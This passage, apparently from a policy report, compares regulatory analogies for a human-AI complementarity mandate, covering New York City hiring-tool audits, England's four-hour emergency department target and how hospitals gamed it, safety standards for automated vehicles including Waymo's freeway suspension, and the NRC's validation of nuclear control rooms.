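Wright and colleagues criticize the law but credit it with some "first steps". It makes employers measure what their software does and think about whether they need it. One company told them that it uses such tools elsewhere but has avoided using them for jobs in New York City. It is unclear whether that reduced discrimination, since the company's recruiters may be more or less biased than the software.

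The other argument for the law is that outsiders can check a published figure, and Gerchick and colleagues did. They found audits run on made-up applicants with randomly generated scores, and selection rates that didn't match the counts in the same table. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition because each group is supposed to be compared with the most selected group.

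They could also work out how much the missing data mattered. Suppose that, besides the 1,000 men and 1,000 women in the first example, 200 applicants didn't give their sex. If all 200 were women and the program rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 240 / 1,200, or 20%, and their ratio would be 0.67. If the program selected them all instead, the ratio would be 1.22. With extreme assumptions like these, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. With the more realistic assumption that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones in sex and race, the share was still 28%.

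This took six researchers hundreds of hours, mostly because the city keeps no central collection and some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. A public register would fix that cheaply, but it would help less with checking a complementarity score. If a clinic published the errors made by its doctors, its program and the two together, anyone could redo the subtraction, but nobody outside the clinic could tell from those numbers whether the doctors had been rushed when they worked alone.

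## The four-hour target in English emergency departments

Unlike New York City, which requires employers to publish a number but sets no pass mark, England has had a pass mark for its emergency departments for more than 20 years, at times with heavy penalties for missing it. The target concerns waiting time, not accuracy, so it is only an analogy for a complementarity mandate. It is a useful one because there is good evidence both that hospitals gamed the target and that it saved lives.

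### The rule and the penalties

The clock starts when a patient arrives and stops when the hospital admits, transfers or discharges them. From December 2004, hospitals had to meet a four-hour limit for 98% of patients. The government lowered the figure to 95% in 2010. The rule has two cut-offs, one for how long each patient waits and one for the percentage of patients the hospital handles in time.

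Managers who missed the target could lose their jobs. In the early 2000s the Department of Health also publicly shamed poor performers through annual "star ratings". Fines came later. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) reports that a hospital that fell below 95% in any week of 2011–12 owed $300 for every patient who had waited too long, when the average payment for treating a patient was $140. A hospital with 2,000 patients in a week would have owed nothing if 100 were late, and $30,300 if 101 were.

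The 95% standard still exists, but the health service last met it for a full year in 2013–14, according to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E*. Performance fell to 70.8% in 2022–23 and had recovered only to 74.9% by 2025–26. Since 2023 NHS England, which oversees the service, has set lower interim targets, first 76% and then 78%. NHS England's *Medium Term Planning Framework* now sets targets of 82% for every trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals) by March 2027 and 85% nationally for 2028–29. Under the framework, a growing share of patients should also leave the department within 12 hours.

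### What hospitals did to meet it

In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in the emergency department. By spring 2004 only 5.3% did, even though more people were coming. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, investigated how much of this improvement was real.

In 2004–05, hospitals' official figures showed that 96% of patients left the emergency department within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had. Some may have misremembered, but the survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, which also suggests that waits got shorter.

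Bevan and Hood list five ways in which hospitals gamed the targets for emergency care. They differ a great deal in what patients got out of them:

| What hospitals did | Likely effect on patients |
|---|---|
| Moved patients out just before four hours | A shorter wait, perhaps with a hurried decision |
| Brought in extra staff while performance was being measured | Faster care that might not last |
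| Cancelled operations during the same period | Faster emergency care, at the expense of surgical patients |
| Kept patients in ambulances outside until staff could see them in time | A wait off the clock, and fewer ambulances for other emergencies |
| Put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds, to meet a separate 12-hour limit | Almost none |

Other parts of the health service responded to targets in worse ways. Ambulance crews had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" some of their times to bring them under eight minutes. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of harm to unmeasured work.

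Bevan and Hood point out that when a hospital reports meeting a target, any of four things may have happened. Care may be good in all areas. The measured care may have improved at the expense of something nobody measures. The hospital may have technically met the target while defeating its purpose. Or it may have missed the target and disguised this in its records. The reported figure is the same in all four cases, so an outsider needs other evidence, such as patient surveys, inspections or the full spread of waiting times, to tell which happened.

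In March 2003 almost nobody in England had been waiting over a year for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10% of those on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. A general trend is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement in England. But nobody systematically audited the English data, and Bevan and Hood conclude that the real size of the gains is unknown. They recommend independent audits, more in-person visits, and some randomness in what inspectors check and when, so that managers can't prepare for the checks.

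### The rush before four hours

Gruber and colleagues had much better data, covering 24.7 million visits to 184 major emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. They found a large spike in departures just before the four-hour limit. For every 1,000 patients who left in the last hour before the limit, 13 left in the 20 minutes after it, compared with about 333 if patients had left at a steady rate. Data from a large American hospital show no such spike.

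Hospitals could have produced the spike by falsifying the times, as some ambulance trusts did. Gruber and colleagues checked the last digit of each recorded wait, since genuine times should end in each digit about equally often, and estimated that hospitals had miscoded fewer than 1% of records. They also note that 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12. A hospital that freely falsified its records would be unlikely to miss by so little. So most of these patients did leave the department before four hours, whatever the reason for moving them.

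The target applied everywhere in England, and there are no systematic records from before 2004, so the researchers could not compare hospitals with and without it. Instead, they estimated its effect from the spike in departures just before four hours, a method that economists call bunching. They counted departures in ten-minute bands and fitted a smooth curve to the bands before 180 minutes and after 400, where they assumed that the target made no difference. Between those points, the curve estimates how many patients would have left at each time without the target. The surplus of departures before four hours matches the shortfall afterwards, and represents the patients who left earlier because of the target.

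Deaths need one more step. Patients who would have stayed past four hours tend to be sicker, so moving them forward raises the death rate among those who leave just before the limit, even if it does them no harm. Gruber and colleagues therefore calculated the rate to expect from this mixing alone:

expected rate = ρ × (rate for patients who would have left before the limit anyway) + (1 − ρ) × (rate for patients moved forward)

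ρ (rho) is the share of patients leaving in the final hour who would have left then without the target. Suppose ρ is 70%, and these patients have a death rate of 2.6% while the other 30% have a rate of 3.6%. The expected rate is 2.9%. If the observed rate is 2.5%, the target has cut the death rate by 0.4 percentage points, or about 14%.

The calculation would be wrong if doctors mostly moved healthier patients forward, because those patients' better health would lower the death rate before the limit. The researchers tested for this using characteristics the target could not change. Patients' ages and the share who came by ambulance matched the prediction. The share of women differed slightly from it, and the patients moved forward had slightly worse medical histories than expected, which would make the estimate of lives saved too low.

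| | Estimated effect of the target |
|---|---|
| Time in the department, all affected patients | 21 minutes shorter |
| Time in the department, patients moved across the line | 59 minutes shorter |
| Admissions to hospital | up 12% |
| Cost of care over 30 days | up about 5% |
| Deaths within 30 days | down 14% |
| Deaths within a year | down 3.1% |

The extra admissions involved little extra treatment, so hospitals probably made many of them just to meet the four-hour target. Bevan and Hood would call that gaming, and it cost the government money. Yet fewer patients died. If the benefit lasted a year and led to no later costs, each extra year of life cost about $43,000, close to the top of the range that Britain's health service normally accepts.

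Either the faster care or the extra admissions could have saved these lives. Patients with more serious conditions had larger cuts in waiting time but no larger rise in admissions, and the fall in deaths was greatest among them. When wards were full, hospitals admitted fewer extra patients, but the fall in deaths was about the same. Both patterns suggest that the faster care saved lives, though the researchers acknowledge in a summary for VoxEU that this part of their evidence is not causal.

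### What critics dispute

Critics have long complained that the target measures a process and does little for the quality of care. The fall in deaths is a strong answer to that, but it doesn't answer their other objections. *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care* cites a study which found that trainees were losing chances to practise skills such as complex stitching, because departments under time pressure passed patients who needed such work to other specialists. Critics also blame the target for hostility between emergency departments and the wards that have to take their patients.

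The mortality estimate measures the effect of the incentive rather than the whole policy, because it compares the target with a world in which the incentive disappears but the extra staff and new computer systems remain. It also assumes that the target doesn't affect anyone outside the 180-to-400-minute range. A patient who has already waited more than four hours can no longer help the hospital's score. If staff left some of these patients waiting ten hours while hurrying others out, the method would miss the harm. The researchers' main checks concern patients who leave early, not those who stay longest.

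Emergency doctors mostly object to the level of the target, not to having a time limit. Their professional body, the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, defends time limits because harm begins after about five hours (RCEM, 2024). A study of more than five million patients in England found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed by six to eight hours (HealthExec, *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*).

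The college complains that a low pass mark encourages hospitals to concentrate on patients they can deal with quickly, as Boothman, Pinedo and Boyle (2025) argue in *Capital Incentive Schemes*. The arithmetic supports this. In Gruber and colleagues' data, about 240 of every 1,000 visits ended in admission to the same hospital. Under a 95% target, only 50 patients may wait more than four hours, so at least 190 of those 240 must be admitted within that time. Under a 78% target, at least 20 must be. Under the 76% target, none need to be, so a hospital could pass even if every patient who needed a bed waited more than four hours, provided it dealt with everyone else in time.

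Short-term rewards may make this worse. In March 2025 trusts could win a share of £150 million, partly for their results in that single month. One trust rose from 67.1% in February to 88.4% in March, then fell more steeply than any other winner in its category. Boothman and colleagues suspect gaming, but they note that the national rise of 1.6 percentage points that month was smaller than a rise two months earlier that had no obvious link to the rewards.

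The scheme for March 2026 was better designed. According to RCEM's *Minor, incentive-driven improvements in A&E performance 'no cause for celebration'* (2026), a trust could qualify by getting 90% of patients through its major department within four hours, but only if fewer than 5% waited 12 hours or more. The second condition gave hospitals a reason to care about patients who had already waited more than four hours. England as a whole still reached only 77.1%, short of its 78% target, and major departments reached 64.1%.

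A more radical option is to drop the cut-off. *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?* reports that a 2019 review for NHS England proposed measuring the average wait, among other things. An hour saved for someone who has already waited six hours would then count as much as an hour saved for someone approaching four.

### Whether complementarity is as close to what patients need

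The four-hour target did good despite the gaming because the easiest honest way to meet it was to treat patients sooner. Faster treatment helps patients even if the hospital's only motive is to avoid a fine.

Complementarity doesn't have this property, because a clinic can also pass by lowering the baseline it is compared against, which doesn't prevent any wrong results for patients. An emergency department can start timing a patient's wait late, as the queues of ambulances showed, but it can't change the four-hour limit.

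Cheating on waiting times is also easier to detect than cheating on complementarity. Patients know roughly how long they waited, so the survey could reveal the gap between 96% and 77%, but they can't know what the radiologist would have decided without the program.

Complementarity is also much more weakly linked to health than waiting times are. Long waits are associated with more deaths, and Gruber and colleagues found that shortening them probably saves lives. A complementary team can still be wrong a third of the time, and in the Swedish screening trial, an arrangement that nobody has shown to be complementary found more cancers.

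The evidence from English hospitals is more favourable to a mandate than Ferrario and colleagues' prediction that firms would do just enough to pass. Hospital managers, doctors and regulators told Gruber and colleagues that hospitals tried to get as many patients as possible through within four hours, whatever the official percentage. Ambulance trusts, by contrast, tended to stop improving once they reached their 75% target. Pride and public attention may lead some organisations to exceed a legal minimum, but it would be unwise to design a law that depends on this.

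For a clinic, the closest equivalent of the four-hour target would be a limit on the team's errors, since fewer errors help patients whatever the clinic's motive. Choosing the limit would take as much care as choosing between 95% and 76%. If five women in every 1,000 screened have cancer, a clinic that told every woman she was healthy would make only five errors per 1,000 and easily meet a limit of 90. The rule would therefore have to limit missed cancers and false alarms separately.

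## Automated driving: safety measured against a human driver

A regulator that limits errors still has to decide how many to allow. Under British law and new United Nations rules, a driverless car should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. Like a complementarity mandate, this standard measures a system against human performance. But it is only an analogy, because it compares the machine with the human and doesn't require the two together to do better than either would alone.

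### The careful and competent driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer with self-driving vehicles than without them. Parliament has to approve the statement before the government can authorise any vehicle under the Act.

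The latest version is a draft in the Department for Transport's June 2026 consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026).

The draft sets the minimum at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers and lists ten principles, most of which describe good driving. For example, a vehicle should obey temporary restrictions at roadworks, respond safely to the emergency services and stay within the limits of its design. It should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. The department assumes that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will also be as safe. That is plausible, but a car could drive faultlessly for an examiner and still fail in a way no person would.

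British law already judges human driving by the "careful and competent" standard, but the consultation found no clear definition of that standard. For automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a concrete definition: someone who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

The department considered a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and left it out. British trials are too small to produce enough data, crash risk varies between types of road, and some police forces' collision records are unreliable. Crash statistics also arrive after the vehicles are on the road, too late to inform the decision to authorise them. Ferrario and colleagues make a similar complaint about complementarity scores. In place of a numerical target, the Act requires the government to assess the whole fleet's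 performance every year.

### The United Nations rules

In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree common vehicle standards, approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules have two versions, one of which is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), that version takes effect unless more than a fifth of those countries object within six months of 30 July 2026. The other takes legal effect in a country only when that country adopts it.

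Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, describes three main duties for manufacturers:

- run a safety management system that covers the car from development to everyday use, with independent audits
- present a "safety case", an argument backed by evidence from simulations, test tracks and public roads, that the car poses no unreasonable risk
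- monitor the cars in service, investigate safety-relevant incidents, report them to the authorities and use them to update the list of known hazards.

The requirements for the driving itself are qualitative. For instance, a car's driving must not cause a collision, but Sidley found no numerical thresholds. According to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on these duties than on strict pass/fail tests. The rules are largely management-based regulation, with a human driver as a general reference point.

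Manufacturers have considerable freedom in applying that reference point. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed text for the official guidance that would let them compare their cars with data on real drivers, a description of good driving, or both. They would have to explain their choice, but the guidance would not treat any approach as better than another. A manufacturer could therefore pick the comparison its car passes most easily, and it would be up to the approving authority to notice that it had done so.

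### Which human driver

The UK's law reform bodies consulted on three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. Everyone who responded agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but otherwise they disagreed. The average driver is an easier standard to beat than the careful driver because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

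Another possible baseline is a careful driver in a modern car that can brake or steer on its own to avoid a crash. That driver and car already form a human-AI team, so this baseline would compare an automated car with a person assisted by a machine.

The choice can easily decide the result. Suppose that over 100 million miles, driverless car X has 130 injury crashes and driverless car Y has 100.

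| Baseline | Injury crashes | Car X (130) | Car Y (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 200 | passes | passes |
| Careful driver | 120 | fails | passes |
| Careful driver with modern assistance | 80 | fails | fails |

A careful-driver standard would keep X off the road. If X would have replaced average drivers, the ban would lead to 70 more injury crashes for every 100 million miles. The same standard would allow Y, which would add 20 crashes if it replaced careful drivers in modern cars.

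The British Act's second aim, to make roads safer than they would otherwise be, partly deals with this. Whether the new vehicles achieve that depends on who or what they replace, which is hard to know. A robotaxi passenger might otherwise have called a taxi, driven an old car or taken the train.

### Why rare crashes take so many miles

Even with an agreed baseline, a safety record has to be very long before it shows much about deaths. If fatal crashes happen independently at a steady rate, then

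chance of no fatal crash = e^(−rm)

where r is the rate per mile and m is the number of miles. Suppose careful drivers have one fatal crash every 100 million miles. A driverless fleet that was exactly as dangerous would have a 37% chance of covering 100 million miles without one. That chance falls to 5% only after 300 million miles. If the fleet had one fatal crash, it would need about 475 million miles to provide equally strong evidence that it was safer, and with two it would need about 630 million.

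Small improvements are much harder to prove. If the fleet really had 20% fewer fatal crashes than careful drivers, it would have to drive about 14 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it was safer at all. The company would probably have changed the software many times by then, so much of the evidence would come from versions no longer in use.

Injury crashes are far more common than fatal ones, so researchers need less time to use them to compare a system's safety with a human driver's. But a system can be good at avoiding minor collisions and still have a rare fault that kills someone.

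### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. In September 2026 it published an analysis of about 271 million driverless miles through June. Its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes, or 82% fewer, than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025, a difference far too large to be chance. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports a larger reduction for serious crashes.

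The gap in injury crashes is so wide that the choice of baseline may not matter much. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as the drivers in Waymo's comparison, Waymo's cars would still have 64% fewer than the careful drivers. If careful drivers with modern assistance had only a quarter as many, the cars would have 28% fewer. But at the invented fatality rate above, 271 million miles would be slightly too few to show an advantage in deaths, even if no one had died.

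The 82% is Waymo's own figure. In July the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, published an independent study of about 50 million miles. It found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. The average can also hide local differences. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception.

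### The freeway suspension

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Campbell's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that, in a separate incident, a car tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. The DMV called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other cities.

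Waymo already knew about the problem. In April, its cars had driven past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator. Waymo suspended freeway rides in May and recalled about 4,000 vehicles. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 incidents by then. Waymo began resuming the rides on 29 July. Monitoring and reporting revealed the fault, but the first round of fixes didn't eliminate it.

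All of this may be missing from a comparison of injury crashes. A car that drives through a work zone and endangers the workers there, but hits nobody, isn't counted.

An overall rate can also hide a weakness on a small share of the miles. In this invented example, a driverless fleet has twice as many crashes as human drivers on freeways and still looks excellent:

| | Miles | Crashes, human drivers | Crashes, driverless fleet |
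|---|---|---|---|
| City streets | 95 million | 380 | 76 |
| Freeways | 5 million | 5 | 10 |
| All roads | 100 million | 385 | 86 |

The fleet has 78% fewer crashes overall. Waymo's cars may also be safer than human drivers on freeways. If so, the suspension could cause crashes by sending passengers back to ordinary cars. The 82% figure is an average, so it can't show whether the cars are safer on freeways.

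Faults in a driverless fleet also tend to repeat. Five of the six Phoenix incidents happened on the same day, 19 April. If one person misses a closure sign, that is weak evidence that the next driver will miss it, but thousands of cars with the same software may all do so.

Britain's draft principles on roadworks and emergency services cover the two situations that Waymo's cars handled badly. A regulator applying them could refuse or restrict a car even if it had a very low crash rate, much as California did. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* likewise adds legal, regulatory and ethical concerns to the comparison of total harm. A complementarity score is also a total count of errors, so it would miss the same problems unless the rule treated dangerous behaviour as an error even when nobody was hurt.

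### What a complementarity requirement would do

The driving standard and the FDA's reader studies each make one comparison, while a complementarity mandate would make two:

| Rule | Who performs the task | What they have to match or beat |
|---|---|---|
| Careful-driver standard | the machine alone | a careful human driver |
| FDA reader study | a human with the machine | the human alone |
| Complementarity mandate | a human with the machine | the human alone and the machine alone |

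The better an automated car drives, the more easily it meets the careful-driver standard. A complementarity mandate would require Waymo to put a supervisor in each car or at a remote screen, and to show that the supervised cars were safer than both human drivers and its driverless cars. Showing this would become harder as the driverless cars improved.

The supervisor would have very little to do. Waymo's figures imply about one injury crash every 1.5 million miles, so someone who supervised 40,000 miles a year would encounter one roughly every 37 years. Few people could stay alert while waiting that long. Some of the crashes would also be another driver's fault, and the supervisor could not prevent them from inside the car.

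Supervisors can also cause crashes by taking over when they shouldn't. Suppose they prevented 30% of the 185 injury crashes, or about 55, but took over needlessly once every 10,000 miles, or 27,100 times. If one needless takeover in 400 led to an injury crash, these takeovers would add 68 crashes, and the team would have 198 and fail. The mandate would then ban the cars, and human drivers would have about 1,025 injury crashes over the same distance. If only one needless takeover in 1,000 led to an injury crash, the team would have 157 and pass.

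These rates are invented, and measuring the real ones would be slow. If supervision cut injury crashes by 20%, a trial would need about 400 million miles with supervisors and another 400 million without them to have an 80% chance of detecting any benefit. Each half of the trial would cover more miles than Waymo's whole record through June.

The case for a human supervisor is stronger where the machine has a known weakness. California's order stops driverless testing on freeways, but Waymo says it will continue testing there with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). A person who sees cones and flashing lights can stop the car. Supervision is therefore a sensible precaution during testing, but this doesn't show that it would make every ride safer.

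Complementarity also fits poorly where a person still does the driving. *UN Regulation No 171* (EUR-Lex, 2024) sets separate rules for driver assistance systems. Software that can't complete a trip by itself can't be meaningfully tested alone, so a regulator could only ask whether drivers do better with it than without it, as the FDA does for radiologists.

The most useful person may also be someone who isn't watching the road. Waymo's recall report describes the Phoenix construction zones as pre-planned, so an office worker with the road agency's schedule might have kept the cars away from them. Under a mandate that tested only supervisors of individual trips, Waymo would get no credit for hiring that person.

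## Nuclear control rooms: testing operators and equipment together

Before the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts the design of a new reactor's control room, it expects the designer to show in a simulator that trained operators and their equipment can together keep the plant safe. The crew must meet limits the designer sets in advance, but it doesn't have to outperform unaided operators or the automation alone. The equipment is mostly conventional automation, so this case is only an analogy for a rule about AI, but it shows that a regulator can test a whole human-machine team without requiring complementarity.

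The NRC's interest in control rooms grew out of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how an instrument wrongly showed that an open valve was closed, and no sensor measured how much water covered the reactor. Since then, certain applicants have had to submit a design that reflects "state-of-the-art human factor principles", which means fitting the equipment to what people can and can't do.

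### How the validation works

The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012), known as NUREG-0711, guides the agency's staff in reviewing control room designs. It covers everything from studying problems at older plants to monitoring operators once a new one is running. Its central test is integrated system validation, which examines hardware, software, procedures and people together. O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues worked out the method for the NRC in *Integrated System Validation* (1997).

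The designer chooses scenarios that cover normal work such as starting up and refuelling, equipment failures, and accidents, including some beyond those the plant must be designed to withstand. Some scenarios should overload the operators or make a mistake likely, to test whether they recover. Others should have no ready-made procedure, such as a leaking steam generator tube when the radiation monitors that would normally reveal it have failed. The operators then have to work out what is wrong from slight changes in pressure and water level. The NRC warns designers not to rely too heavily on textbook accidents or scenarios expected to end well.

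The simulator should match the planned control room closely, including the lighting, the noise and the delay before a reading reaches the screen. The test crews should resemble the people who will run the plant. Designers shouldn't use members of their own organisation, pick the best crews or reuse people from earlier tests. Participants train until their performance levels off, but they don't practise the test scenarios.

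The designer then measures several things at once:

| Measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Plant performance | whether a cooling system keeps working |
| Main tasks | how long the crew takes to diagnose a fault |
| Secondary tasks | how long an operator takes to find the right screen |
| Situation awareness | whether the operators' picture of the plant matches its real condition |
| Workload | how demanding the operators find the work |
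| Physical fit | whether operators can see a display and reach a control |

The test has to show that crew members coordinate well with each other and with colleagues elsewhere in the plant, though teamwork isn't a separate measure.

The designer sets a criterion for each measure and labels the measure either "pass/fail" or "diagnostic". The pass/fail measures determine whether the design is acceptable, and the diagnostic ones help explain what went wrong or nearly went wrong.

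A criterion can come from engineering analysis. For example, if calculations showed that fuel would overheat 30 minutes after a pump failed, the crew might have to restore cooling within that time. The NRC also allows criteria based on an existing system, the record of many earlier systems, or expert judgment. A criterion can therefore be relative, but it compares the system with other systems, not with the crew or the automation working alone.

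### A rise in reactor power

The American company NuScale Power designed a plant whose operators would run up to 12 small reactors from one control room. NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2020), the staff's review of that design, reports that the integrated validation took seven weeks and that NRC staff observed two of them. It also describes a separate test of how many operators the plant would need, in which crews faced abnormal events and emergencies on several reactors at once.

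In one event, the power and electrical output of a single reactor increased. The operators noticed the change on that reactor's display within seconds and checked other readings from the same reactor to confirm their diagnosis. In the scenarios that NRC staff observed, the operators completed all the tasks, maintained adequate awareness of the plant, and appeared to have a manageable workload.

Using several measures can reveal risks that a single count of successes and failures would miss. Suppose the crew has ten minutes to respond and takes four, but afterwards the operators can't say what the other 11 reactors were doing, and they rate their workload at 90 out of 100. The designer would learn that a second problem at the same moment might have overwhelmed them.

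NuScale ran another staffing test in May 2019 to find out whether three licensed operators would be enough. According to NuScale Power's *Revised Staffing Plan Validation Test Report* (2020), two crews each went through three demanding scenarios. To pass, they had to complete required tasks within time limits. Workload ratings and questions about the state of the plant were diagnostic. Both crews passed every scenario with time to spare. They made minor mistakes, mostly in communication and administration, but never operated the wrong component.

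### Why complementarity would be the wrong test here

A complementarity test would make little sense for this plant. No one could usefully measure how the operators perform alone, because three people can't run 12 reactors without instruments and automatic controls. The automation alone would be a very hard baseline to beat. NuScale's safety analysis doesn't rely on operator action in the accidents that the plant must be designed to withstand. If the automatic systems handle such an accident fully, a crew can at best match them, and the plant would fail the test.

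The NRC's limits avoid this problem because they don't get stricter as the automation improves. But a crew might pass some scenarios just by watching, so meeting the limits doesn't show how much the operators contribute. To deal with this, the NRC requires designers to test every human action that their analysis identifies as important for safety. NuScale identified two such actions, both for accidents more severe than those the plant must be designed to withstand. Its crews completed both within the time that the company's risk analysis assumed.

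### What happens after a failure

When a crew misses a criterion, the designer records a "human engineering discrepancy" and investigates its cause. If the measure was pass/fail, the designer has to resolve the problem before the NRC accepts the design. The designer must also fix less serious problems that could affect safety, or justify leaving them alone.

The designer should check whether several small problems could be dangerous together, and whether one problem is a sign of others. If a bad label makes operators confuse two controls, for instance, other labels may need checking. After fixing a problem, the designer would normally repeat the kind of test that exposed it. NRC staff also audited NuScale's results, partly to ensure that design changes prompted by the testing hadn't undermined the validation.

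Once a plant is running, the NRC doesn't expect its owner to repeat the full validation periodically. The owner has to track how well operators perform, for example during regular simulator training, and find and correct the causes of any serious decline. Tracking performance could reveal the kind of skill loss that researchers suspected in the Polish colonoscopy centres, because operators can practise an emergency in a simulator without putting anyone at risk.

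Later changes to the control room may need a new validation if they alter the operators' tasks or make them harder. Even an improved layout can cause mistakes at first, because operators may reach for a control where it used to be. Designers of new plants also have to review problems at older ones and include the tasks that caused trouble in their validation scenarios.

### Weaknesses of the method

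Six successful runs are weak evidence about a plant that may operate for decades. If crews failed one run in ten and the runs were independent, the chance of six passes in a row would still be 0.9⁶, or about 53%. The evidence from the 2019 test is even weaker, because each crew did three runs, so the runs weren't fully independent. The spare time helps, though, because a crew that needs four of its ten allowed minutes gives more reason for confidence than one that finishes with seconds left.

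NuScale's tests also departed from the NRC's advice. Everyone in the 2019 crews had taken part in the earlier integrated validation, so they may have known the control room better than new operators would. Some observers in that earlier validation had helped design the control room. NuScale argued that designers are well placed to notice when a feature isn't working as intended. The NRC accepted the arrangement because the criteria for the most serious problems were objective and the team included two independent observers, among other safeguards.

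A simulator can't reproduce every pressure of real work. The NRC notes that tests may leave out conflicts between safety and production. An operator in a test has no manager worrying about lost electricity sales. Crootof and colleagues point out that people in complex systems often fail when caught between such goals, so a good simulator result is little evidence of how a plant's owner will treat an operator who wants to shut a reactor down.

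Designers also have to judge how much workload is too much, and their criteria may be lenient. NRC staff can object before the test begins, and for NuScale they reviewed the scenarios and the test plan early enough for the company to fix problems with its method. Outsiders can check less, because the public version of the 2019 report omits the scenario details, the average workload score and the number of discrepancies, which NuScale considers proprietary.

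The method also takes a lot of work. NuScale needed a detailed simulator, trained crews and observers, weeks of testing, and time to write and rehearse the scenarios.

### New rules for new reactors

In March 2026 the NRC adopted Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules for new reactors. The rules took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. The law firm Perkins Coie describes the rules' treatment of staffing, training and human factors as performance-based and risk-informed, which generally means stricter requirements apply where the danger is greater.

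Other requirements may also change. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the NRC issued Part 53 during a wholesale revision of its regulations that Executive Order 14300 required.

The NRC can also accept a design process before the control room is finished. When NRC staff reviewed NuScale's later US460 design, they found that the process gave reasonable assurance that the final control room would comply, even though the human factors design wasn't complete. This is closer to management-based regulation than to a performance test, because it relies on the company to carry out the rest of a good plan.

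NUREG-0711's validation chapter dates from 2012 and has no separate test for software that learns from data. It does require scenarios in which operators monitor important automatic systems and handle equipment failures. NRC staff watched NuScale's crews face scripted automation failures and concluded that the displays let the crews tell whether the automation was working. But NuScale's control room has alarms for automation failures, while an AI program that misses a tumour usually raises no alarm. A comparable test for AI would therefore need many errors that look like normal output.

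### What could carry over to AI

Crootof and colleagues compare the NRC's approach with two others. US railway rules specify details of the equipment, down to using no more than seven colours on a display. The NRC has a general rule and puts the details in guidance. The FDA's human factors guidance for medical devices is more general still, presumably because the users and their surroundings vary more. Most AI tools also have varied users and surroundings, so a detailed rule that suits one workplace could easily be wrong for another.

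They also advise regulators to state what the person is there to do. Correcting errors is only one of the nine roles they list. A judge might stay involved in sentencing because defendants deserve a decision from a human being, or because someone has to give reasons. Such a judge could fail on a complementarity score, but a test of the judge's actual role might check whether the reasons make sense.

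Frequent updates would make the NRC's test very hard to copy. If a vendor updated its program every month, a seven-week validation would be out of date before it ended. Limiting full tests to changes that affect users' tasks would help, but a retrained model can give different answers while its screen looks the same. A regulator could also let the vendor compare the old and new versions on the same cases, as the FDA does for some updates to detection software, and require a new test with users only if the answers changed enough.

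Thousands of users are less of a problem when they do similar work. NuScale tested a standard control room design before anyone had built the plant, and whoever builds one must check that the finished control room matches the design. Similarly, a vendor could test its scan-reading program with a representative group of radiologists, and each hospital could then check its own training, staffing and workflow. But hospitals differ more than control rooms built to one design, so some would need local tests, and a regulator couldn't send staff to watch each of them for two weeks.

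Stored scans can partly replace a simulator, as they do in reader studies. Many other jobs have no such substitute. In hiring, for example, employers rarely find out how the people they rejected would have performed.

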